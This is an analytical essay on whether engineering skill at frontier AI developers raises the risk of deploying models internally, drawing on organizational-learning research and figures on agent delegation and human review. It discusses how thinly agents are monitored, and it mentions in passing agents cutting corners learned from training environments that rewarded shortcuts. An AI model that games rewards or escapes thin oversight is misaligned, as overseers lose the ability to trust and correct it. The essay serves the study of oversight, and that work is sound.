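# Why technical expertise may raise deployment risk at frontier AI developers

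## The claim and the background it needs

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their engineers use a new model to write code, run experiments and check other models, often before anyone outside the company has used or tested it. During that period, the company largely decides for itself how much work to give the model, what to let it access and how closely to monitor it.

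The people who trained a frontier model know it best, but research on organizations gives some reason to doubt that they will judge its risks well. Barbara Levitt and James March described how practice can tie an organization to an inferior method. Danny Miller argued that the strengths behind a company's success can also cause its decline, and William Starbuck studied how organizations that keep succeeding come to misjudge their risks. They developed these ideas by studying other kinds of organization, decades before anyone deployed a frontier model, so applying them to AI developers is an inference. Testing it requires a clear account of what these companies do with their own models, and of what "expertise" and "risk" mean in this setting.

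### How internal deployment differs from public release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, was the first long treatment of internal deployment. It defines the term as making an AI system available for use only within the organization that developed it. A system can stay in internal use for months before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

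Employees may use an earlier version of a model than the public ever gets, because a company can start using a system at any stage of its safety work, including before it has added the safeguards that customers' versions will have. Stix and colleagues give the example of "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Developers experiment with these models in their research but don't release them to the public.

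An internal copy of a model can also have wider permissions than a customer's copy, which usually cannot reach the developer's own systems. The internal copy might have access to the company's computing clusters, source code and training data, and might be able to change the code that will train its successor. Stix and colleagues describe granting these permissions as a strategic choice for the company, because each added permission makes the system more useful but harder to oversee.

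Developers face much less commercial pressure to add safeguards to a model that only their employees use. Before a public release, concern for their reputation and customers gives them reason to spend money on reliability. Safeguards also tend to reduce what a model can do, so engineers who want its full performance have a motive to loosen them.

Finally, developers may discover what a system can do by using it themselves, which the software industry calls "dogfooding". Stix and colleagues argue that without thorough testing beforehand, a company is likely to find security holes and safety problems only after something has failed. By then, its staff may have built their daily work around the system.

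Stix and colleagues call much of this speculative because outsiders could see so little of what happened inside the companies. Their argument rests mainly on incentives and on what is technically possible. It is useful for identifying where problems could arise, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they do.

Since then the companies have published more about how much of their own work AI does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for Apollo Research, collects their figures. Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that goes into the company's main codebase. Claude also "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026, which means that agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. (Agents are AI systems that carry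 out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser.) OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labor. That figure was 3.1 in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which adds that people still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

Few outside checks apply when a developer uses a system internally before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that legal obligations apply mainly once a company releases a system externally. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a similar gap in private assurance, where outside assessors mostly exclude internal use before release. Outsiders therefore have fewer chances to correct a mistake in the developer's own judgment.

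### Two kinds of expertise and two errors of judgment

The word "expertise" covers two skills, and a person can have one without the other. Building expertise is skill at designing, training and improving AI systems. Operating expertise is skill at judging how a system will fail in use and limiting the harm from those failures. A researcher who can raise a coding agent's test scores has building expertise. Someone with operating expertise knows which of the agent's credentials would let it delete a production database, how long it would take to revoke them, and whether anyone would notice a deletion overnight.

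Building expertise and operating expertise overlap somewhat. Someone who designed a training environment may know that it rewarded shortcuts, and can guess where the agent will cut corners later. But people acquire the two skills from different feedback. A builder can often learn within days whether a change improved a score. Serious failures in use are rarer and can go unnoticed, so a company may run agents for months without learning much about how they fail. A developer can therefore have very strong building expertise and much weaker operating expertise, and the claim about deployment risk concerns this combination.

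Poor deployment judgment can involve either of two errors. One is overrating a system's reliability, which means thinking it fails less often than it does. People who then rely on the system more than its actual reliability warrants are showing overtrust. It is easy to overrate a system whose performance varies between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents. They succeeded at 79% of training-run checks and completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. A researcher who mostly asks for checks on training runs sees an agent that works about four times in five, and could easily expect the same of it on inference code, where it fails three times in four.

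The other error is to underrate a system's capacity for harm. A team can know the exact failure rate and still misjudge how much harm a single failure might do. That harm depends on what the agent can reach, how long the failure goes unnoticed and whether anyone can undo it, and a success rate measures none of these. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the "privileged" tasks that set internal models apart, including generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the infrastructure for development and deployment. Faults in this work raise the stakes because they can pass into later systems, including those the company sells.

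### Three strengths of the claim

"Technical expertise may raise deployment risk" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weak version of the claim is that skilled builders still make both errors often enough that a company cannot treat their skill as a substitute for safeguards. It would count against this version if skilled teams wrote down before deployment how often and how badly an agent would fail, and were right without help from outside reviewers or operating specialists. A serious failure at a highly skilled company supports only the weak version, because it shows that skill was not enough on that occasion but not whether a less skilled company would have done worse.

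The middle version of the claim is that expertise raises confidence faster than it improves deployment judgment. On this view, experts may judge better than novices but be worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right less closely. Suppose novices are 60% confident in their forecasts about an agent and right 55% of the time, while experts are 90% confident and right 70% of the time. The experts are more accurate, but the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 5 points to 20, and people tend to base decisions about permissions and review on confidence. Evidence that accuracy rises as fast as confidence when people gain expertise in building AI systems would count against this version. A proper test has to measure confidence and accuracy in the same people, using forecasts of failures in use, because experts could be well calibrated about which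 training method will score higher and still be overconfident about deployment.

The strong version is that more expert developers run more risk, other things equal. This does not follow from the middle version, because skill also makes systems fail less often, and that benefit could outweigh the harm from overconfidence. The "other things" should not include the amount of delegated work or the level of review, because holding those constant would remove the main route by which overconfidence could cause harm. The fairer comparison is between developers with similarly capable models and under similar market pressure, each free to decide how much to delegate and how much to check. If the more expert developers in that comparison suffered no more harm than the others, the strong version would be wrong. However, only a handful of companies work at the frontier, and the most expert of them are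 likely to have the most capable models as well. Support for the strong version will therefore probably have to come from experiments or other industries, which would make it less certain.

### How a more reliable system can produce more unreviewed failures

An invented example shows how an improvement in reliability can leave a company worse off. The quantity to watch is the number of failures that nobody checks:

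unreviewed failures = tasks delegated × failure rate × share unreviewed

A hypothetical developer gives its agents 1,000 tasks a week. The agents fail at 1 task in 1,000, and staff review 90% of the work. A year later, the developer has a better model that fails at only 1 task in 5,000, so staff give it ten times as many tasks and leave 60% of the work unreviewed.

| | First year | A year later |
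|---|---|---|
| Tasks delegated per week | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Expected failures per week | 1 | 2 |
| Share unreviewed | 10% | 60% |
| Tasks reviewed per week | 900 | 4,000 |
| Unreviewed failures per week | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The system became five times more reliable, and staff now review more than four times as many tasks. Even so, unreviewed failures have risen from one every ten weeks to more than one a week. To bring them back to the old rate, the company would have to review 95% of the new workload, or 9,500 tasks a week, which would cancel much of the benefit of delegating.

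The arithmetic alone does not prove overtrust. A company might calculate the figure of 1.2 and correctly decide that it is acceptable. The company would be making a mistake if it looked only at the failure rate and concluded that the work had become safer.

The formula also relies on simplifying assumptions. It assumes that reviewers catch every failure in the work they read, which overstates their effectiveness, and that they choose what to read without regard to danger, which understates it. It also treats all failures as equally harmful. A fuller version would multiply the result by the average harm per failure, which rises with the agent's permissions.

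The share unreviewed is the hardest term to determine in practice. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity at the companies that report on it. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. If only human review counts, the share unreviewed is already close to 100% and can barely rise, so the number of unreviewed failures depends almost entirely on the number of tasks and the failure rate. If review by other AI systems also counts, the share is nominally far smaller, and the answer depends on how much those monitors miss.

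### Explanations other than overtrust

A developer could delegate too much and check too little even if it judges its systems accurately, most obviously because of competition. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warn that market pressure may drive companies to hand most of their software research and development to agents. Pistillo and colleagues explain that this pressure grows over time because, once agents do most of the work, the steps that still need a person hold up everything else. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company in this position may see the danger clearly and accept it because it expects its rivals to do the same. If so, an enforceable agreement to slow down should lead to more review. Overtrust would persist under such an agreement, since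 people who believe a system is safe see little reason to check it.

Haste can look like misplaced confidence from outside, but it has a different remedy. When agents produce more than people can read, reviewers may approve work they have not understood or pass the job to more agents. Giving the same reviewers more time should reduce errors from haste, but it should do much less for errors from misplaced confidence, because a confident reviewer may not use the time.

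Commercial incentives can operate even without a close rival. Safeguards take money and computing power, while some of the harm from a failure may fall on the public. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that within a week, work on other models had taken up about 85% of the computing capacity this freed. That is an understandable use of expensive equipment, and it gives some idea of how strong the incentive to keep working is. If incentives are the main cause, making companies liable for more of the harm should lead them to tighten their safeguards, even if their estimates of the risk stay the same.

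Experts and outsiders might also misjudge capable agents equally, because nobody has long experience of running thousands of them inside a company. If this novelty explains the errors, they should shrink as experience accumulates, and skilled insiders should do no worse than others with the same information. If expertise causes overtrust, insiders should instead be more confident than equally informed outsiders but no more accurate, and their confidence should grow after each success.

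The companies' public statements do not establish which explanation is right. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI systems that fully design their own successors. Continuing to delegate more research after saying this looks more like accepting a known risk than like overtrust. But a company can be modest about the future in general and still be too confident in a particular agent doing a particular job. The most useful evidence would be specific forecasts by the people who approve deployments, recorded before they know the outcome.

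## Competency traps and misleading lessons from experience

Without such forecasts, the people who approve a deployment must rely largely on how earlier deployments went. Research on organizations gives two reasons why even a long, successful record can mislead them. Practice can make an inferior method look like the best one available, and good results can reinforce habits that did not cause them.

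*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) reviews research on how organizations learn from the past and describes both competency traps and misleading lessons from experience. Levitt and March argue that organizations learn by turning experience into routines, which include procedures, rules, technologies and shared beliefs. People use a routine more often after it has met a target and less often after it has missed one. Routines outlast the people who developed them because new staff pick them up through training and imitation. But the new staff receive "the lessons, but not the history". For example, an AI developer might require a certain test before each deployment because a model once failed in a particular way. A few years later, staff may know that they have to run the test but not why, so they can't tell whether it still matters for a very different model.

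Levitt and March add that organizations distinguish success from failure much more sharply than they distinguish degrees of either. A developer could therefore record a deployment that nearly caused harm as a success, just as it would one that never came close.

### How skill can lock in a worse method

An organization that could use several methods simultaneously learns which one to choose and how to use it well. Practice with a method improves its results, and better results lead people to choose it again, which gives them more practice. This helps the organization if the method is the one with the most potential. Otherwise, the organization can fall into what Levitt and March call a competency trap, where it does well enough with an inferior method that it never gets the practice needed to make the superior one worthwhile.

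Suppose a method's performance equals its potential (the best result anyone could get from it) multiplied by the firm's skill in using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Method A has a potential of 0.6 and the firm's skill with it is 0.9, so it performs at 0.54. Method B has a higher potential, 0.9, but the firm's skill with it is only 0.5, so it performs at 0.45. Each time the firm uses a method, it closes a tenth of the remaining gap between its skill with that method and full mastery.

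A firm that always picks the better performer will use A every time and never try B. The table compares what the firm gets from A with what it would get by switching to B.

| Use | Performance if the firm stays with A | Performance if it switches to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.540 | 0.450 |
| 2nd | 0.546 | 0.495 |
| 3rd | 0.551 | 0.536 |
| 4th | 0.556 | 0.572 |
| 5th | 0.561 | 0.605 |
| 7th | 0.568 | 0.661 |

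After four uses of B, the firm would perform at 0.605, above the 0.60 it could reach with perfect mastery of A. A short pilot would not reveal this, because B scores below A's starting level of 0.54 in each of its first three uses. The firm would need seven uses of B to make up for those early losses. Each further use of A widens the gap that B would have to close.

The firm stays with A because it is already skilled at it. A less skilled firm, with a skill of 0.5 in both methods, would get 0.30 from A and 0.45 from B, so it would choose B immediately. By its fourth use of B, it would outperform the more skilled firm, 0.572 to 0.556. This is one way the strong version of the claim, that the more expert organization ends up worse off, could be true. However, the result depends on the numbers. If A had the higher potential, the skilled firm's head start would only help it.

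According to Levitt and March, a new method can still replace the old one if its potential is sufficiently greater or if the organization learns it quickly. If each use closed half of the skill gap, B would reach 0.675 on its second use, and a single trial would be enough to reveal its advantage. The risk of a trap is higher when an organization quickly settles on whichever method has done best so far.

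To apply the example to AI, let A be a developer's familiar in-house tests, B an unfamiliar method from outside the company, and performance the share of serious failures that a method finds before deployment. This mapping is only illustrative, since the numbers for potential and skill are made up. One difference it brings out between testing and, say, manufacturing is that the developer never learns this share. Staff can count the failures their tests found but not the ones the tests missed, so they might not notice even if B had overtaken A.

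The other is that a developer can use both methods. If A and B missed failures independently of each other, running both would find about 75% of failures, compared with 54% for A alone, even while the staff were still bad at B. The value of an outside method depends on how many failures it finds that the in-house tests miss, so a developer that rejected one because it found fewer failures than those tests would be making the wrong comparison.

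### Confident lessons from uninformative results

In superstitious learning, people feel strongly that they have learned something from experience but are wrong about what their actions caused. The psychologist B. F. Skinner reported a simple version in pigeons in 1948. He gave them food at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and they began to repeat whatever they had been doing when the food first appeared, such as walking in circles.

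An organization can also draw misleading lessons when success comes too easily. In very good times, or when targets are low, almost any routine will succeed. People credit the routine they happened to be using, use it more, and stop trying others. Levitt and March point out that the organization then becomes committed to routines it adopted early and more or less arbitrarily, even though its members sincerely feel they have learned. Comparison with rivals can have the same effect. If every firm in an industry aims for the industry average, some firms will stay above it for years and keep counting themselves successful, whatever routines they use.

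AI developers may be vulnerable to this because serious failures are rare. Suppose one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each week and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The first has a 95% chance of avoiding an accident for a year, and the second has a 99.5% chance. A year without an accident is therefore very weak evidence of which level of risk a developer faces. Even so, staff at the riskier company could easily conclude that their review process had kept them safe.

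*The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) treats this as part of a wider pattern. It argues that organizations learn most readily from what is close at hand, so they neglect the long run and the wider system around them. Organizations also overlook failures. As people get better at a task, they keep to the work they do well and fail less often. Their record becomes mostly successes, and if they generalize from it to a different kind of work, they are likely to overestimate their chances.

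Levinthal and March apply this reasoning to nuclear safety. People who work in that field almost never experience a major accident, so most of them will probably overestimate their ability to prevent one. This is a deduction, and they did not measure any engineer's confidence. They also expect promotion to add to the problem, because organizations promote people with successful records. Some of that success was luck, so senior managers tend to expect better outcomes than they will get.

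Quick fixes can also hide a problem. Levinthal and March observe that when people at the operating level adapt to a difficulty, they reduce the pressure on their superiors to change the policy. By analogy, engineers who respond to each of an agent's mistakes by adding a line to its instructions might make it less likely that anyone reconsiders its permissions.

### A test using bank mergers

Mergers are a good setting for testing these ideas because a company that buys many others gains plenty of experience but little clear feedback. Once it has absorbed a firm, nobody can easily separate that firm's results from its own. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, argued that managers in this position judge their skill by how much experience they have. Their confidence can then grow faster than their competence, which Zollo calls a "confidence trap". This is close to the middle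 version of the claim about AI developers, that expertise raises confidence faster than it improves deployment judgment.

Zollo surveyed the 250 largest US bank holding companies in 1996. Of the 164 that had made acquisitions since 1985 and had not been bought themselves, 51 replied. The analysis covers 29 of these banks and 167 acquisitions. Most of the other respondents had made too few acquisitions for Zollo to measure how varied their experience was.

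A senior manager at each bank rated its acquisitions on a five-point scale, from "many problems" to "great". For each new acquisition, Zollo compared the share of the bank's earlier acquisitions rated in the top two grades with the bank's stock return over the three years after the new acquisition. Zollo measured returns relative to those of companies of similar size and valuation, and controlled for other factors that might affect the outcome, such as the quality of the acquired bank and how fully the buyer integrated it.

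Managers' ratings of their banks' acquisitions had almost no relation to the stock returns that followed (a correlation of 0.06). The better managers thought their past acquisitions had gone, the worse the next one tended to go. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived past success, a typical difference between banks, was associated with a three-year return about 21 percentage points lower. The number of past acquisitions had no clear effect by itself.

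Zollo then found that the link between believed success and later returns was stronger at banks with more acquisition experience. It was weaker at banks with more written tools for managing acquisitions, such as checklists, manuals and staffing models, and at banks with more varied experience, meaning that the banks they had bought differed more in quality. The table combines Zollo's estimates to show how returns changed with a one-standard-deviation rise in believed past success. "More" means one standard deviation above average.

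| Type of bank | Change in three-year return |
|---|---|
| Average on all three factors | −14 points |
| More experience | −32 points |
| More written tools | +5 points |
| More varied experience | 0 points |
| More experience and more written tools | −13 points |

Zollo suggests that writing things down helps because managers have to spell out what they think caused what, and because they hear about each other's mistakes. Varied experience makes it harder to assume that the next case will be like the last. Both explanations are plausible, but Zollo counted the tools without measuring how good they were or whether anyone used them. The result may instead reflect that well-run banks wrote more manuals.

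The main result also has other possible explanations. A bank that has had an unusually good run will tend to do worse next time, even if its managers aren't overconfident. Zollo acknowledges this, so he puts more weight on the finding that the link strengthens with experience. A harder problem is that the managers gave all their ratings in 1996, after the acquisitions. Someone disappointed by a recent merger may remember the earlier ones more favorably, which would produce the same pattern. Zollo also inferred confidence from these ratings instead of measuring it directly.

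*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (Zollo, 2009), the journal version, reports the same main findings. It presents the problem as particularly affecting rare, complex decisions whose results are hard to assess. Approving a powerful new model for internal use fits that description fairly well. The study gives some support to the middle version of the claim, but it covers 29 banks in the 1980s and 1990s, which are very different from an AI developer, so applying its findings to one remains an inference.

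### Where practice does improve performance

In many other settings, practice clearly helps. Studies of aircraft factories from the 1930s onward found that the labor needed for each airframe fell as a factory built more of them. Levitt and March give the approximate relationship as:

cost of the nth airframe = cost of the first × n^(−a)

The constant a sets the speed of learning. If a is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the labor cost by about a fifth. Researchers have since found similar curves for many products, firms and countries, although the speed varies a lot. Levinthal and March accept that learning generally raises average performance and makes results more reliable.

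There is some evidence of the same pattern in AI use. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The difference was 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and 4 points after further adjustments for factors such as the choice of model and the user's country. The company notes that early users may have been more skilled to begin with, and that people who got poor results may have left. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, so the measure might miss errors that neither the user nor Claude detected.

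Feedback probably explains the difference between the aircraft factories and the banks. A factory manager learns the cost of every airframe soon after workers finish it, but a bank manager may never find out whether a merger was worthwhile. At an AI developer, expertise in building systems grows from feedback like the factory's, and expertise in operating them grows from feedback more like the bank's, so practice should improve expertise in building much faster.

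These problems are not a reason to put inexperienced people in charge. Levitt and March insist that organizations do learn despite them, and that it is only fair to compare learning from experience with other ways of making decisions. Those alternatives, such as careful analysis in advance or bargaining between departments, also produce mistakes.

### What happens when the models keep changing

Frontier AI developers replace their models every few months. Frequent replacement could free them from old routines or make their old lessons wrong sooner. In the two-method example, the outcome depends on what a new model changes.

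Suppose a new model behaves so differently that the developer's skill with both methods drops to 0.5. Method A now performs at 0.30 and B at 0.45, so the developer switches to B and escapes the trap. But if each new model wipes out only the skill the developer has recently gained with B, switching may never be worthwhile, because the developer must use B seven times to make up for the initial loss in performance.

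Worse, the new model may fail in ways the in-house tests weren't designed to find. The potential of A might then fall from 0.6 to 0.4, while the staff remain as skilled and confident as before. If the old and new models each had 100 serious failures, the tests would find 54 in the old model but only 36 in the new one. Staff could easily conclude that the new model was a third safer, when the tests had become worse at finding failures.

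*Chasing a Moving Target* (Posen and Levinthal, 2012) casts doubt on the idea that a company in a fast-changing field should keep trying new methods. It simulated 25,000 organizations, each choosing repeatedly among ten options with unknown chances of success. Occasional shocks changed the odds for about half of the options. When shocks were rare, organizations did better by exploring more than they would in a stable world. As shocks became more frequent, the best strategy was to explore less, because new knowledge went out of date before an organization could get much use from it. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (Denrell, 2025) cites it as an established possibility that long searches are not worthwhile when the options keep changing in value.

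The size of a change may matter as well as its frequency. In *Driving Performance via Exploration in Changing Environments*, Marino, Aversa and colleagues (2015) studied 30 years of Formula One racing, including the designs of more than 300 cars. The more radical the rule changes in a given year, the less teams benefited from experimenting with new components. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of fitting new parts into a car that the team already had to redesign.

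A developer that keeps its familiar tests through several generations of models is therefore not necessarily in a trap, since it may have judged correctly that it would not have time to master anything else. But neither study deals with rare disasters. In the simulation, the loss from a failure exactly equaled the gain from a success, and a bad season in Formula One mostly means losing races. A developer that misses one severe failure could lose far more than it gained by keeping its usual tests, so the case for trying other methods is stronger than these results suggest. The simulated organizations also gave old results as much weight as new ones, even after a shock had made the old ones obsolete. A company that discarded outdated evidence could adapt faster.

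There is some direct evidence that AI developers quickly revise certain routines, in this case the design of "harnesses", the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and turns it into an agent. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns developers that harnesses contain assumptions about what Claude cannot do, and that these go out of date as the model improves. An engineer at Anthropic described an example in March 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks too early when it seemed to be running out of room in its working memory, so the engineer's team built a harness that regularly cleared the memory and started a fresh agent. The next model the engineer used, Opus 4.5, largely did not do this, and the engineer dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages.

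Simplifying the harness was hard. The engineer first tried cutting it back drastically, but could not match the original's performance and struggled to tell which parts that performance had depended on. Removing one part at a time worked better. Levitt and March describe much the same difficulty. The harness preserved the team's solutions, but there was no clear record of which ones still mattered, and the difficulty had arisen within months.

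One part the engineer cut back was a second agent that tested the first agent's work. It had run after every stage, but with Opus 4.6 it ran only once, at the end. The engineer judged that this check was unnecessary for tasks the new model could handle reliably, though it still helped with harder ones. That is a reasonable way to decide when building applications, because the engineer could open the finished application and see whether it worked. Margin trimming, or cutting safeguards step by step after successes, rarely comes with such a test. A team that removes a safety check may see no difference for months, whether or not the check was still needed.

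## The Icarus paradox and the effects of success

Success can lead a team to drop a single safety check, but it can also change a whole company, including which departments have influence and what managers pay attention to. *The Icarus Paradox* (Miller, 1990) argues that the strengths behind a company's success, carried to excess, cause its decline. The title refers to the figure in Greek myth who flew so high that the sun melted his wax wings. Miller summarized the argument in a 1992 article with the same title.

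### How success narrows a company

The process starts when a company does well because it is unusually good at something, such as engineering, and its managers sensibly spend more on engineering and promote engineers. The engineering department gains influence over budgets and strategy, which it uses to favor the work it does best. Other departments find it harder to keep good staff or win arguments. Over time, people come to treat the company's methods as doctrine rather than choices, so anyone who questions them seems not to understand the business.

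*The Architecture of Simplicity* (Miller, 1993) calls the end result a "simple" company, whose goals, strategy and culture all center on one theme at the expense of everything else. A company in a competency trap merely sticks with a method it knows well, while the companies Miller describes push the method past the point where it works.

Managers may not notice when they pass that point. In *Review of The Icarus Paradox by its Nostalgic Author* (2017), Miller explains that managers' early lessons are accurate, because refining the company's main strength does raise profits. Later refinements stop helping, but managers keep believing in them, and their learning becomes superstitious.

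Miller describes four paths of decline, each starting from a different strength.

| Path | Original strength | How the company declines | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftsmen become tinkerers | Careful engineering, for high quality or low cost | It perfects its products and loses sight of its customers | Texas Instruments |
| Pioneers become escapists | Invention | It pursues breakthroughs that few people can use | Wang Laboratories |
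| Builders become imperialists | Rapid growth | It expands into businesses it doesn't understand | ITT |
| Salesmen become drifters | Marketing | It relies on promotion while its products go stale | Chrysler |

Craftsmen and pioneers are the types closest to a research-led company. Craftsmen go wrong because the engineers who make the product also judge its quality. By their own measures it keeps improving, so they have little reason to ask whether customers still want it. Pioneers go wrong because their most admired people would rather work on the next invention than make the last one dependable.

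Researchers at an AI developer could act like tinkerers and spend months raising a test score by a few points that make no difference to users. They could also act like escapists and move on to the next model before anyone had worked out how the current one fails. The second habit matters more for deployment risk, because the company would still be using the current model.

### How Miller chose the cases

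Miller says he had the idea for *The Icarus Paradox* while waiting for a plane. He and his colleagues had spent about 15 years studying successful and unsuccessful types of company, and he realized that each unsuccessful type looked like a caricature of a successful one. He sketched the four paths and listed companies that might have followed them. Then he wrote a chapter a week, filling in the details from *Fortune*, business cases and biographies. The book's publicity mentions research on more than 200 companies, but he formed the theory before he compiled the case histories that illustrate it.

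This is a reasonable way to develop a theory. It can show that a path is possible and how one step might lead to the next, but not how often companies follow it or whether narrowing causes their decline. Suppose that 60 out of 100 successful companies narrow their focus and 40 stay broad, and that 30% of each group later declines. Someone looking for companies that narrowed and then declined would find 18 examples, even though narrowing made no difference. To discover this, they would also have to count the 42 companies that narrowed and kept doing well, and the 12 of the 40 broad companies that declined.

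Many of the most successful companies would decline even if success had no effect on them, because exceptional results usually involve some luck, which tends not to last. BCG's *Why You Should Never Believe Your Own Success Story* (2025) reports a study of 22,000 companies in which only 17% of those that had significantly outperformed their sector kept their advantage over the next five years. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) reports that of the 35 companies with available data praised in the 1982 bestseller *In Search of Excellence*, 30 became less profitable in the five years after the book's study and 5 became more profitable. Competition can also cause decline. Kmart improved its purchasing and inventory management during the 1990s but still went bankrupt, because Walmart and Target improved faster.

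Hindsight also affects how people describe a company. Dell topped *Fortune*'s list of most admired companies in February 2005. Two years later, after its results had worsened, commentators accused it of complacency and hubris. Rosenzweig points out that Dell had looked for new markets that suited its manufacturing skills. Critics could have called it complacent if it had stayed out of those markets, or arrogant if it had tried something very different. He also cites an experiment in which Barry Staw told people that their group had performed well or badly, although the groups had done about equally well. Those told that their group had done well remembered it as more cohesive and more open to change.

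Rosenzweig doesn't discuss Miller, but his objection seems to apply. Miller relied on the business press and biographies, the sort of sources Rosenzweig distrusts, and his labels are flexible enough to fit most declines. A company that invested heavily in new inventions before it failed can be called an escapist, and one that kept refining its old products can be called a tinkerer. A fairer test would be to have people label companies before they knew how each one turned out.

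Miller's retrospective does not answer the selection objection. He recalls adding examples because he wanted to "prove my case", but more examples chosen in the same way would not have helped. He concedes that he was never happy with the book's remedies, since there is no easy way to persuade a star manager to abandon a winning formula. He also says managers found it hard to tell when refinement had gone too far. If nobody can recognize the turning point until after the decline, the theory is of little use as a warning.

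### Stronger tests of the theory

Miller answered the critics better in his later research. *What Happens After Success* (Miller, 1994) compared periods after long success with other periods in the histories of 36 companies. After long success, companies tended to change less, take their methods to extremes, gather less information and adapt poorly to outside events. Miller called this support "tentative". A later study by Miller and Ming-Jer Chen, summarized in NYU Stern's *Success and failure in cognitive learning*, found that firms used fewer types of competitive action after periods of high revenue.

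These studies suggest that success narrows companies. *The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) examined the separate question of whether this narrowing does any harm by studying the US airline and trucking industries. The government suddenly deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, which made many old strategies obsolete. The researchers measured each company's success by its profit margin relative to the industry median over the previous five years. They measured strategic persistence by how little seven indicators, such as marketing expenses per mile, varied over the next five.

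The table gives their main results. Each coefficient is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the factor, after adjusting for company size, range of business and whether the chief executive had recently changed.

| | Airlines | Trucking companies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 25 | 125 |
| Past success and later persistence | 0.83 | 0.24 |
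| Persistence and change in performance | −0.82 | −0.13 |

More successful companies changed their strategies less in both industries. Companies that changed less also saw their performance fall further, but in trucking this result was only borderline statistically significant, and persistence explained just 2% more of the variation between companies.

Regression toward the average could account for much of the trucking result. Companies with high profits before deregulation had further to fall, and they were also the more persistent ones. Audia and colleagues did not adjust for past performance when they estimated the effect of persistence on decline, but their published correlations allow a rough check:

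adjusted link = (−0.12 + 0.44 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.25²) ≈ −0.01

Persistence has a correlation of −0.12 with change in performance and 0.25 with past performance, while past performance has a correlation of −0.44 with change in performance. Holding past performance constant almost eliminates the link between persistence and decline. The airline result is much stronger, but it is based on only 25 companies.

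Another weakness is that the measure of persistence covers only the years after deregulation, so a company that immediately adopted a new strategy and then kept it would count as persistent.

The same researchers also ran a laboratory experiment that assigned success at random, which addresses regression toward the average. In it, 168 final-year students each ran a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds, each representing a year. Some received better advice at the start, which created groups with low, moderate and high success. For the first eight rounds, expanding the sales force and advertising worked well. Then the simulated government opened regional markets to competition and growth slowed, so price cuts and alliances became more effective. The students had several warnings, including an official notice one round before the change.

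Students in the more successful groups persisted more with the old strategy (coefficient 0.40), and those who persisted more had larger falls in profit (coefficient −0.74). Most students realized that the government had changed the rules, but those who were more aware of the change were no less likely to persist. By analogy, engineers may know that a new model behaves differently and still supervise it in the old way.

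The students could also pay for confidential advice from executives who had supported the company head's ideas or from those who had questioned them. Successful students bought about as much information overall as the others but slightly less from critics (a correlation of −0.18). They were also more satisfied, set higher goals and had more confidence in themselves and their strategy. Once Audia and colleagues accounted for all these factors, the effect of past success on persistence fell from 0.40 to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant. It is less clear how much the critics' advice mattered, because consulting them had only a weak link with changing course (−0.11) before adjustment for the other factors and a strong one afterward.

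The experiment is good evidence that the successful groups were slower to adapt, but success may not be the only reason. Those groups had also received more detailed advice about which strategies would work, and they may have persisted because they trusted it. Both studies also measured how far performance fell, not who finished ahead. The most successful companies could have fallen furthest and still done better than the rest, so these results do not establish the stronger claim that greater expertise leaves an AI developer worse off.

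Audia and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings on airlines and trucking apply to high-technology industries, where change is continuous and harder to anticipate. AI development fits that description.

### From commercial decline to accidents

Miller tried to explain why companies lose customers and profits, not why they have accidents. An AI developer could cause serious harm while its revenue was growing, or lose its market without harming anyone. An escapist might be safer than a thriving company, since few people would rely on its inventions. The theory is relevant to deployment risk only if success also weakens the people and procedures that catch failures.

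Success could raise deployment risk by giving the research department more power. A frontier AI developer owes much of its success to people with building expertise. If influence follows success, they will gain more say over budgets and deployments, while people with operating expertise, such as security and reliability engineers, will lose it. A craftsman company that neglects its marketing staff loses sales, which eventually alerts its managers. But a developer that neglected its operating specialists would detect fewer failures, which could look like an improvement.

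Internal deployment eases this problem for some faults and worsens it for others. Because the builders are also the users, they quickly find faults that interrupt their work, whereas a craftsman may take years to learn that customers are unhappy. But they have no such advantage with rare or hidden failures, and no outside customers to complain about them.

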